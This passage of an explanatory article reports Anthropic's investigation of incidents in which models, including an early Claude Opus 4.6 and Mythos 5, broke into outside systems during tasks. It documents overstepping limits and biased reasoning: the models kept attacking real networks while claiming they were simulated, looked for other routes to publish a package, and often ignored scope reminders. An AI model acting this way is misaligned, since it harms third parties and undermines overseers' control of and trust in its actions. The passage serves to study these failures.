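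Anthropic looked for motives in the models' written reasoning and internal activity, and reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It found no grudge, wish to survive or other goal beyond the assigned task. In some cases the models tried to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, which an agent determined to keep running would be unlikely to do, and broke into outside systems after that attempt failed.

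Anthropic instead blamed recklessness (the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm) and biased reasoning (they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing). In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It later decided it had trusted those statements too readily.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real when it wasn't in the middle of the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

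Mythos 5 often carried on even when it noticed that its target might be real. At one point in the rerun incident, stronger evidence of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model wrote down this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. After an explicit notice that it had reached the public internet, it no longer used its original route to publish the package, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

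This looks much like Russell's coffee robot. The model had a task, other people's systems were useful for completing it, and the model didn't give those people's losses enough weight to stop.

Another of Anthropic's experiments fits less well with the picture of an agent that reasons consistently from its goal and the rules. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. If the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of runs. If the model had already taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A consistent agent would treat the reminder the same way in both cases.

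Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue the attack. Selection during training could produce this tendency if persistence had usually earned reward. Pretraining could also produce it, because it teaches a model to continue text, and by then the text was largely a record of the model's own attack.

Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the reinforcement learning tasks having directly rewarded it. More exercises in good behaviour made it rarer. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the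 environment was simulated, which was true in this case.
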